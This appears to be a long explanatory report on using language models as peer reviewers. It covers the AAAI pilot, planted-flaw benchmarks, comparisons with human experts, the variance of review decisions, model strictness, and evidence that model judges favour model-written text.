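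3. **Self-critique.** GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft, reread the draft against the paper to look for unsupported claims, and revised it.
4. **Quality check.** A smaller model, o4-mini, read every finished review without seeing the paper. It flagged problems such as offensive language, signs of bias and clues to the authors' identities.
5. **Human inspection.** The team read all the flagged reviews. It had also inspected output from the first 30% of papers before processing the rest.

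The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, so less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the credits and agreed not to keep the papers. Even without the donation, the cost would have been a small part of the conference's budget.

The reviews contained few bad references. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found one real error, a genuine paper attributed to the wrong venue. They had told GPT-5 to ignore preprints when searching for related work. This spares authors a comparison with unreviewed papers, but much new work in machine learning first appears as a preprint, so the model could easily mistake a duplicate for something new.

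Before the pilot, AAAI (2025) promised that the model would not replace any human reviewer, give scores or make automatic decisions. The reviews also contained no recommendations. AAAI said that "human experts will review all LLM-generated content", but the team seems to have inspected only part of it before release. Many authors may therefore have been the first people to read the machine reviews of their papers.

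The machine review arrived in the first phase, alongside at least two human ones. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers to drop, and authors could respond to it only if their paper survived this phase. The review gave no score, but it could still contribute to a rejection without the authors having a chance to correct its mistakes.

### What authors and reviewers thought

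Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, and 2,009 of them covered machine reviews. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Machine reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. The largest gaps were 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points the respondent hadn't considered.

Human reviews did better on the other three. Respondents thought machine reviews dwelt more on minor issues (by 0.38 points), made more technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Machine reviews also found more errors, which is consistent with their making more, because a reviewer that raises more objections will usually raise more good ones and more bad ones.

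Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the machine reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the machine review had found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. These answers favor using both kinds of review over replacing one with the other.

The respondents chose to take part, and 57.8% of them had expected the reviews to be useful before they saw any. They also knew which reviews a machine had written. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about machine reviews, at most one for every 40 papers. Authors supplied 65% of the answers about human reviews but only 29% of those about machine reviews. They may well judge reviews of their own papers more harshly than committee members would, which would favour machine reviews in the overall comparison. Biswas and colleagues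 analysed the two groups separately and found a stronger preference for machine reviews among authors.

Only 13.8% of reviewers said the machine review had changed their evaluation of the paper or how they interpreted it. That is low if machine reviews are meant to improve decisions, though reviewers may not notice when a review influences them. AAAI can't compare decisions made with and without a machine review, because it gave one to every paper. If it had withheld the machine review from a random tenth of papers, it could have measured the effect on acceptance.

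### The planted-flaw test

Because opinions about a review don't show whether it catches real problems, Biswas and colleagues created SPECS, a benchmark named after the five review stages. They had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference to produce 783 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. The AAAI system and the same model with a single prompt both reviewed every copy, and another model judged whether each review had identified the flaw.

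| Type of flaw | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found at the matching stage | Found in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

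Dividing the work into stages clearly helped, so a test of a single prompt can underestimate what a venue could achieve with the same model. The system still did worst on significance. Its final review caught fewer significance flaws than the stage devoted to them, because it left out some that the system had already found. This suggests that the system had trouble recognising which findings mattered.

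The test counts flaws found but not false complaints, so a reviewer could raise its score by objecting to almost everything. Human reviewers didn't take the test, so the result doesn't show whether 63.9% is better or worse than a typical person would manage. Flaws planted by one OpenAI model may also be unusually easy for another to spot.

### Machine reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, set a harder standard for machine reviews. They used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service created at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. These experts had far better working conditions than a journal normally offers. They wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

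Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the instructions the experts had received and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. King and Worthington used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the reviews so that no model judged its own work. GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was the choice both times. The machine review won 132 pairs and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas, including methods, framing and use of sources, and usually preferred the machine review in each.

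*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair. They chose the model's review in 26 of 30 judgements. The sample is small, but because the judges were human, the result is hard to dismiss as a model's bias toward model-written text.

King and Worthington also tested whether GPT-5.5 favored the machine reviews for their style, since models can prefer text written by other models. They rewrote the human reviews in the machine's style and repeated the comparison. The machine reviews kept their advantage, as they did when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length. These checks make style and length unlikely explanations. They can't rule out a preference for the kind of content models produce, such as comments on every part of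 a paper, because rewriting a review doesn't change which points the expert chose to make.

The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review seemed thorough but often not whether it was right. GPT-5.5 also made its main comparison without the manuscripts. When it had them in a later check, it preferred the machine review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026). A separate audit found that the manuscript contradicted 57 of 1,039 assessed claims in the machine reviews (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). The audit counted mistakes about the wider literature only if the manuscript itself contradicted them.

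Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, praises the study's robustness checks but relays criticisms from other researchers, who say that almost all of the papers were quantitative, that a model generated the seven areas, and that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects well. King and Worthington describe a wider mix of papers, including purely qualitative ones. The overall ranking didn't use the seven areas, so the criticism of them doesn't affect it.

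The point about expertise is more serious. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge reviews and got a much closer result, with GPT-5.2 matching or beating the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The two studies used different models and papers, so the judges' expertise may explain only part of the difference. In a 2026 study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers did better than ChatGPT, raising more detailed and varied points.

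King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after a machine review than after a human one, or what would happen if a whole field adopted machine reviewing. They worry that adoption across a field could narrow research and give a few AI companies too much influence.

### A model as the first reviewer

Bhargava and colleagues published their proposal in *Management Science*, where submissions rose from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. They want each journal to use a model tailored to its own standards to review every paper on arrival. The paper's authors would then write a short reply or withdraw the paper, but they couldn't revise it at this stage. Human reviewers would receive the paper, the machine review and the reply. The model would focus on matters such as clarity and methods, and the journal would forbid it from recommending acceptance or rejection.

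This fixes the problem at AAAI, where some papers were rejected before their authors could respond to the model's review. Bhargava and colleagues also hope the exchange would save enough time for two human reviewers to do the work of three.

They use a mathematical model to show when this would work. Each human reviewer estimates a paper's quality with some random error, and so does the machine. Reviewers who see the machine review give it a weight w in their own estimate. If M is the variance of the machine's error, H the variance of one human's error and n the number of human reviewers, the variance of the error in their average is:

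w² × M + (1 − w)² × H / n

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, because their separate errors partly cancel out. The first term stays the same because every reviewer has read the same machine review and picked up the same mistake.

In one example, Bhargava and colleagues compare three human reviewers with two who spend the same total time and are supplemented by a machine review with a weight of 20%. Adding the machine review lowers the error variance slightly, from 0.476 to 0.463, even though the machine is less accurate than any of the humans.

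| Reviewers (same total human time) | Weight on machine review | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.476 |
| Two | None | 0.598 |
| Two | 20% | 0.463 |
| Two | 50% | 0.650 |
| Three | 20% | 0.385 |

Dropping the third reviewer makes decisions less accurate, and the machine review only just makes up for the loss. A journal that can still find three reviewers would do better to keep them. The gain also depends on how much weight reviewers give the machine review. In this example, two reviewers outperform the original three only if that weight is between about 15% and 31%. A journal can't set the weight, but it could estimate it by hiding the machine review from a random group of reviewers, as Bhargava and colleagues suggest.

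These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real journal. They also hold only if the machine's errors are random. If the machine consistently undervalued unusual papers, for example, the formula would not include the harm.

King and Worthington suggest a way to use fewer human reviewers. As Turner describes it, a journal would publish its official review prompt, and authors would run it as often as they liked before submitting. They would send in the final machine review with a letter explaining where they disagreed with it. The editor would get a second machine review using a secret prompt and consult human reviewers only on the hard cases.

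Bhargava and colleagues lean towards keeping the tool and its prompt from authors before submission, and AAAI also withheld its exact prompts. Access helps authors find real problems early, but it also lets them polish a paper until the model reports no more problems. This matters little while the review is only advice. If a good machine review lets a paper bypass human reviewers, authors have a strong reason to game it, and the editor would have to rely on a secret prompt to catch them.

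### Advice and decisions

An author who receives twenty comments can act on the three good ones and ignore the rest. An editor has to decide whether any of the twenty is serious enough to reject the paper, and whether other papers deserve the place more. Nitpicking wastes some of an author's time, but it can get a good paper rejected if the editor takes a long list of weaknesses as a sign of poor work.

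Most of the evidence for machine reviews concerns advice to authors. RapidPeer told its experts to help authors revise and not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so King and Worthington compared how well people and a model give advice. They acknowledge that they didn't test acceptance decisions. A follow-up to the AAAI pilot, described in UT Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), covers usefulness and factual accuracy but not decisions.

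Turner gives the example of Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and asked Claude to review a paper he had already submitted to another journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. The suggestions could help him even if rejection would have been the wrong decision. Turner concludes that models can do more of the work of improving papers, but that an accountable person should decide what a field ought to read.

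The AAAI results give some reason to expect models to be weaker at decisions. The system missed more than half of the planted flaws in significance, and in written comments on the pilot, respondents complained most often that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Selective venues reject many sound papers on those three criteria.

Some decisions also depend on what a journal values. One journal may want a surprising result from a small sample, while another may prefer a dull result that is almost certainly right. A model can point out the small sample to both, but win rates between reviews can't show which journal's policy is better. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a statistics blog post, proposes treating a model's contributions to review as decision policies that people can contest, with explicit trade-offs.

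A venue can take a machine review written as advice and use it, unchanged, to make a decision. Boston University's *artificial intelligence is the future of peer review* quotes Howard Bauchner, a professor of pediatrics, who wants an initial machine review to help editors screen papers and choose which to send to outside experts.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) contains a simple model of what could happen if every paper had to satisfy a machine referee. Suppose the machine has the wrong answer to some question. Papers written with AI repeat the mistake. Among the original papers, a share q reach the right answer, but the referee sees them as dissenting and accepts each with probability r. It accepts every paper that agrees with it. Readers rely on a summary of the accepted papers, which is correct only if the share of papers written with AI stays below this limit:

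1 − 1 / (q × (1 + r))

If original papers are right 80% of the time and the referee accepts a quarter of dissenting papers, the limit is 1 − 1 / (0.8 × 1.25), or zero. A referee that accepted fewer dissenting papers would preserve the machine's mistake even if nobody used AI to write papers. This result assumes, pessimistically, that the referee is no more likely to accept a dissenting paper when the paper is right. Human reviewers who see the machine's objections can still accept such a paper.

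## Do model verdicts match expert judgement?

A venue that lets a model influence its decisions needs to know how often the model would reach the same decision as its experts. This is difficult to determine, partly because experts disagree with each other, so a model can't match all of them.

### How often two committees disagree

NeurIPS measured human disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by giving about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021 they differed on 23.0%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had accepted 22.7% of the 2021 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the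 other accepted.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the 2014 data. After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, it finds a correlation of about 0.55 between the two committees' average scores for a paper. This limits how closely any model can match a committee, because each committee's scores are partly luck. Even a model that predicted exactly the average score a paper would get from an unlimited number of committees would have a correlation of only about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with any one committee's scores. A model can therefore agree with a committee somewhat more than a second committee would, because its scores vary less by chance. If it agreed almost perfectly, the most likely explanation would be that it had access to the decision.

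Current models don't always give the same paper the same score either. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores across the ten runs to only 56.5% of the papers.

### Four models and 200 published articles

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four current models, two proprietary and two open, on papers that had already passed peer review. Each model reviewed the same 200 articles, published in 2026 by 20 journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate ranged from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest, which implies an average of 92.5% for the other two. Three of the four models therefore recommended major revision or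 rejection for nearly every article.

Hamroun goes too far in treating the harsh verdicts as false alarms because editors at leading journals had accepted all of these articles. A published paper can still have problems worth fixing, and "major revision" is often a step towards acceptance. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, and 66 of them (86%) recommended major revision or rejection. Those manuscripts were first drafts and the journal rejected half of them, so their reviews should be harsher than reviews of finished articles. Even so, Hamroun's 75.6% is not obviously harsher than human reviewing. It would also help to know how many of the 605 reviews recommended rejection, which matters far more to a screener than a request for changes.

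The differences between models are harder to excuse. All four reviewed the same articles, yet one would have asked for major changes to 35 of them and another to all 200. Human reviewers also differ in strictness, but a journal uses many of them, so a paper with one harsh reviewer may also get a lenient one. A journal that used one model for every paper would apply that model's strictness to every author. And if the model gave all 200 articles the same bad verdict, its verdicts wouldn't help editors tell which articles are better.

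Models can also be more lenient than human reviewers. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers rejected 73.3% of them, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini each rejected 2%. In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) tested six OpenAI models on computational linguistics papers, and o3 and GPT-5 came close to the human rate of recommending about 67% of submissions. Similar rates don't show that the models and humans recommended the same papers, since two reviewers who each recommended 67% of papers at random would give the same verdict on only 56% of them.

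### Finding a flaw that is certainly there

Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. Each model found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. This result is easier to interpret than the verdicts because the flaws are known to be present. For that reason, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that researchers should test review systems on finding errors instead of imitating human reviews.

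Other planted-flaw tests also found large differences between systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 with a structured reviewing procedure caught 61.3% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in machine learning papers, while the open models caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. An editor therefore learns very little from a claim that "AI" finds or misses most errors unless the system is named.

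*FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers also overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance, so a detection rate of 60% may be better than a typical reviewer's.

Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, so a second or third model is worth the money if the aim is to find mistakes. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A missing control or an unreported exclusion can be as serious as a wrong number, but it leaves no sentence that a model could flag. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also accumulate when an editor pools several systems.

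### Reviews for ICLR and *Nature Communications*

Fichtl and colleagues compared both the verdicts and the criticisms of models and human reviewers. They found a correlation of 0.62 between GPT-5's scores and the average human scores for 50 ICLR papers. This is higher than the 0.55 between two human committees at NeurIPS, but with so few papers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.77. The two open models' scores didn't track the human scores. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) also found a correlation of only 0.15 between open models and human reviewers.

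GPT-5's scores were also much too high. Human reviewers gave the ICLR papers 4.3 on average, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and the two open models gave them 7.9. GPT-5 gave even the rejected papers 6.4 on average, higher than the 5.2 human reviewers gave the accepted ones. Unlike the open models, GPT-5 still ranked papers in roughly the right order, so a conference could correct for its high scores by raising the cut-off.

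To compare the criticisms, Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to split each review into separate concerns and match those that made the same point. They added 31 papers accepted by *Nature Communications*, whose reviews are public. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised at ICLR, while a single human reviewer covered 27%. At *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%.

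Much of that lead comes from the number of concerns GPT-5 raises. A typical GPT-5 review contained 36 concerns and a typical human one 11, and when Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. It covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones. But many of its 36 concerns matched nothing a human reviewer had raised. Some of those may be good points that the human reviewers missed, but somebody has to check them all to find out.

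GPT-5 also attached a recommendation to every weakness it raised, often an extra experiment or analysis. People attached one to 69% of the weaknesses they raised, and more often asked for a clarification or a change to the text. This difference could matter a lot to an author with no budget for another experiment.

Fichtl and colleagues then had GPT-5 rate the quality of the reviews from 1 to 7. For the ICLR papers, it gave its own reviews 6.7 and the human ones 3.5. This is weak evidence of quality, because GPT-5 was rating its own work. The result for Llama is more informative, because it suggests that a review can look as good as a person's even when its verdict is worthless. Llama's reviews also got 3.5, although its scores were useless for telling good papers from bad. Of its 50 ICLR reviews, 47 contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution".

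### Two medical studies with opposite results

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied 119 *BMJ Open* articles and concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. King and Worthington describe the human reviewers' points in that study as more detailed and varied than ChatGPT's.

Zancanaro and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion at the cardiology journal. They chose 20 manuscripts that the journal had accepted and 20 that it had rejected. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote the machine reviews in "deep research" mode, in which a model searches for sources before answering. The researchers asked each model for a thorough review to the standards of a leading cardiology journal. Two investigators then rewrote all the reviews in one format, removing bullet points and other signs of machine writing. Two experienced editors scored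 the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

The editors gave the machine reviews an average of 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The machine reviews did better on focus, balance, suggestions, precision and clarity of recommendation. An editor can judge most of these qualities without working out whether a review's main objection is right. The *BMJ Open* comparison looked at the substance of the points instead, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Differences between the models may also explain some of it, because a deep research mode does far more work than an ordinary chatbot does for a reply.

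The cardiology study found no clear difference between models and human reviewers in how often they agreed with the journal's final decision. The models' recommendations matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9%), leaving out manuscripts on which the reviewers were evenly split. Zancanaro and colleagues call the models "non-inferior", but the sample is too small to support that. The data are compatible with models matching the decision anywhere from 26 percentage points less often than the reviewers to 17 points more often.

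The comparison may have been unfair in both directions. The editors had read the human reviews before deciding, which should make those reviews match the decisions better. On the other hand, all 40 manuscripts have since been published, so a model searching the web could have found the finished paper. Fichtl and colleagues turned web search off to prevent this.

In initial screening, the errors that matter most are rejections of papers the journal would accept. The models recommended rejecting five of the 20 manuscripts that the journal accepted, while the human majority would have rejected two of 16. These samples are too small to conclude that people make fewer such errors, but a journal would struggle to defend a false rejection rate near one in four.

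Zancanaro and colleagues counted "major revision" as a vote for publication, whereas Hamroun counted it with rejection. The choice matters because every machine review in the cardiology study recommended either major revision or rejection, so all of them were harsh by Hamroun's measure.

The models also agreed with individual human reviewers more often (87% of the time) than those reviewers agreed with each other (80%). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.73 and 0.54. One would expect this if the models were more consistent than the people. Oddly, individual reviews by both models and people matched the journal's final decision only about 68% of the time. Perhaps the editors also considered something that reviewers tend to leave out, such as how much the journal needed another paper on the topic.

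### Scientists rate individual criticisms

The Carnegie Mellon study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), had scientists rate individual criticisms instead of verdicts, because two reviewers can both recommend rejection for different reasons, and one of them may be wrong. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in fields they knew, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

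On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically level with that reviewer. These results are impressive because the judges knew the subject and the models were compared with the best reviewer of each paper. But the instructions limited the models to five criticisms a paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. People often add small corrections as a courtesy to the authors, which would lower their average score. A model that had to pick its best five criticisms would leave these out, so some of GPT-5.2's lead may come from the limit.

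The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer. Most of these mistakes occurred because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor issues.

Criticisms from two different models also overlapped more often than those from two people (21.0% versus 3.1%). *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* cites an analysis of 75,800 ICLR reviews that also found excessive agreement among AI reviewers. Models can notice the same problems and still differ in how severely they judge them, so these findings don't necessarily contradict Hamroun, whose models disagreed sharply.

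| Study | Models | How it compared reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of points | People did better |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Match with the journal's decision | No clear difference |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Ratings by two editors | Models did better |
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | Human concerns covered, for equal numbers of concerns | About equal |
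| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | Ratings by GPT-5 | GPT-5 did better |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Scientists' ratings of each criticism | GPT-5.2 did better |

Researchers rarely ask authors to judge the reviews, although authors have to act on them. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, looked at about 20 evaluations and found that only a handful used authors or peer reviewers as judges. In one of these, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors at AAAI preferred the machine reviews on most criteria, but they didn't have to answer every point, and authors may prefer whichever review gives them less to do. Li has seen a model produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper, and notes that nobody has tested machine reviews in an ordinary revision, where authors must reply to each comment.

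### What models and people look for

About a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written or heavily edited by models, by one detector's estimate. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared the strengths and weaknesses in these reviews with those in human ones. The machine reviews put more weight on reproducibility, scalability and practical application, and less on clarity, relevance and impact. They also gave scores a point higher on average. Reviewers who rely on a model may be more generous or less careful to begin with, so the model may not explain the whole gap.

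Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, studied ICLR and NeurIPS reviews up to 2025, and their results partly conflict with those of the other study. They used a classifier to label the topic of each sentence. Reviews that showed signs of model assistance had more summary and more comments on surface clarity, but less on originality and replicability. The other study found more attention to reproducibility and less to clarity. Wu and colleagues looked at assisted reviews from earlier years, and polishing a review with a model is different from having the model write it. In both studies, models drew attention away from a paper's contribution, whether described as originality or impact.

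A shift in emphasis needn't change the verdict, since Wu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between what a review discussed and the score it gave. But two other studies suggest that recent models' criteria could disadvantage particular kinds of paper. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that models tended to score papers that mainly exposed failures, risks or limitations lower than papers proposing new methods, even when experts had rated the two about equally. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) examined reviews of conference papers with at least 15 pages of appendix and identified the section each criticism concerned. Much of the newest models' criticism concerned the appendix, which human reviewers often skim. The models may catch real errors there, but thorough documentation also gives them more material to criticise.

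The most direct test of which judgements are useful comes from finance. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers presented at two leading finance meetings in 2024, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. The model's training data ended before the meetings, so it couldn't recall the outcomes. A paper it scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published, after adjusting for the authors' reputations.

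All of that predictive power came from the model's ratings of correctness and exposition. Its ratings of originality and significance added nothing, and giving it a referee guide that stressed importance didn't help. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in accounting papers and with GPT-5. The meetings' organisers had presumably already rejected most unimportant papers, which would make the remaining differences in significance harder to detect. Both models are also old. Still, the result is consistent with the AAAI system's poor record of detecting planted flaws in significance. Scores like these would be most useful to journals that publish any sound paper, whatever its importance.

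## Do models favour prose like their own?

When GPT-4o refereed finance papers, its ratings of their exposition helped predict which ones leading journals would publish. Clear writing often goes with careful work, but authors can now have a model write clearly for them. If screeners score model-written prose higher regardless of the quality of the research, authors who write without a model will lose places to people whose research is no better.

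Suppose a conference finds that its machine reviewer rates model-written papers more highly than its human reviewers do. At least four effects could explain this.

| Effect | What gets a higher score | Would switching to another reviewing model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Model-written text, compared with human text of equal merit | Only if the model favours its own output in particular |
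| Family preference | Text from related models, usually by the same developer | Yes, if the new model comes from another developer |
| Preference for polish | Smooth, well-organised prose, whoever wrote it | Probably not |
| Leniency | Submissions in general, or weak ones, whoever wrote them | Sometimes, since models differ a lot in strictness |

Many researchers use "self-preference" more narrowly, to mean that a model favours its own output over text by both other models and people. "Own-model preference" is a clearer name for that.

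The four are easy to confuse because model-written papers tend to be polished and, at some venues, weak. They also need different remedies. If leniency raises every paper's score equally, a conference can correct for it by raising its cut-off. Raising the cut-off doesn't correct for leniency that helps weak papers most, or for a preference for polish.

### The original finding

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries in pairs. If two models judged the same pairs only on quality, the percentages of pairs in which each picked its own summary should add up to 100. They added up to more than 100, so at least one model in each pairing of models was favouring its own summaries.

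Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. This correlation is some evidence for the researchers' idea, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

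Later work suggests that the effect is smaller and less consistent. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measures would have counted a strong model as biased for preferring its own answers to a much weaker model's, even if its own were better every time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews the research since 2024 and reports that only about half of the previously reported cases pass a stricter test. In one study of 20 models judging pairs of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text.

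### Choosing between two abstracts

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour things that other models have described. For each of 100 scientific papers, they gave a model the full text without the abstract and had it write a new abstract of about the same length. The same model or another one then compared the new abstract with the original, in both orders, and chose which paper to include in a literature review. The researchers did the same with product descriptions and film summaries, and asked a few people to make the same choices.

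| Item | Text written by | Models chose the model's text | People chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so only 17 percentage points of the 78% figure for papers suggest a bias that models have and people don't. Even that gap is uncertain, because six research assistants made the human choices for each kind of item, and they weren't experts in the papers' fields. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the result for papers inconclusive because models might write better abstracts. The evidence of bias is much stronger for products, where people clearly preferred the human text.

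Picking a paper for a literature review is also easier than judging whether to publish it. A screener that reads the whole paper has much more information than the abstract alone provides, which should reduce any effect of the abstract's style.

Żatuchin used the same data to test for own-model preference. The same five models had written the texts and chosen between them, so he could compare each model's choices when it was offered its own text with its choices when it was offered another model's. He allowed for differences in how appealing each model's text was and how often each model picked model-written text. For papers, models chose their own abstracts over the human ones 60.5% of the time and other models' abstracts 61.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, own-model text had an advantage of 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. He would almost certainly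 have detected an advantage of five points.

So these models favoured model-written text in general, with little or no extra preference for their own. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

The re-analysis also found that the order in which the two texts were shown determined 40% of the choices in the median run with usable records. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this effect on average, but it also pulls the results towards 50% and may hide part of a real preference. A funder that ranks proposals by comparing them in pairs, as Stanford Impact Labs does, should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

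### Related models

A model might still favour text from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. The models answered general prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs, though none judged its own.

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing the support each family's answers received from judges of the same family with the support they received from other judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from the others. All four families showed some favouritism, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing judges' support for their own family's answers with their support for other families' answers mostly measured quality. It made Qwen look strongly biased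 and Yi hardly biased at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Żatuchin's result. Two answers to an open question can differ in what they claim as well as in style, whereas Laurito's abstracts described the same papers. Żatuchin's data also included only one pair of models from the same developer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is too few to test for family preference.

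For scientific papers, the closest evidence comes from Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They had GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR papers and found that this raised scores from GPT reviewers more than scores from a Claude reviewer. They see this as consistent with self-preference. But they had no papers rewritten by Claude, so GPT reviewers may respond more to rewriting by any model.

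### Why models might do this

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, based on the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of the text. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. If familiarity is the cause, a model's preference for its own writing is a special case of a preference for familiar text. We would then expect many models to prefer similar prose, since they learn from similar data and often write alike.

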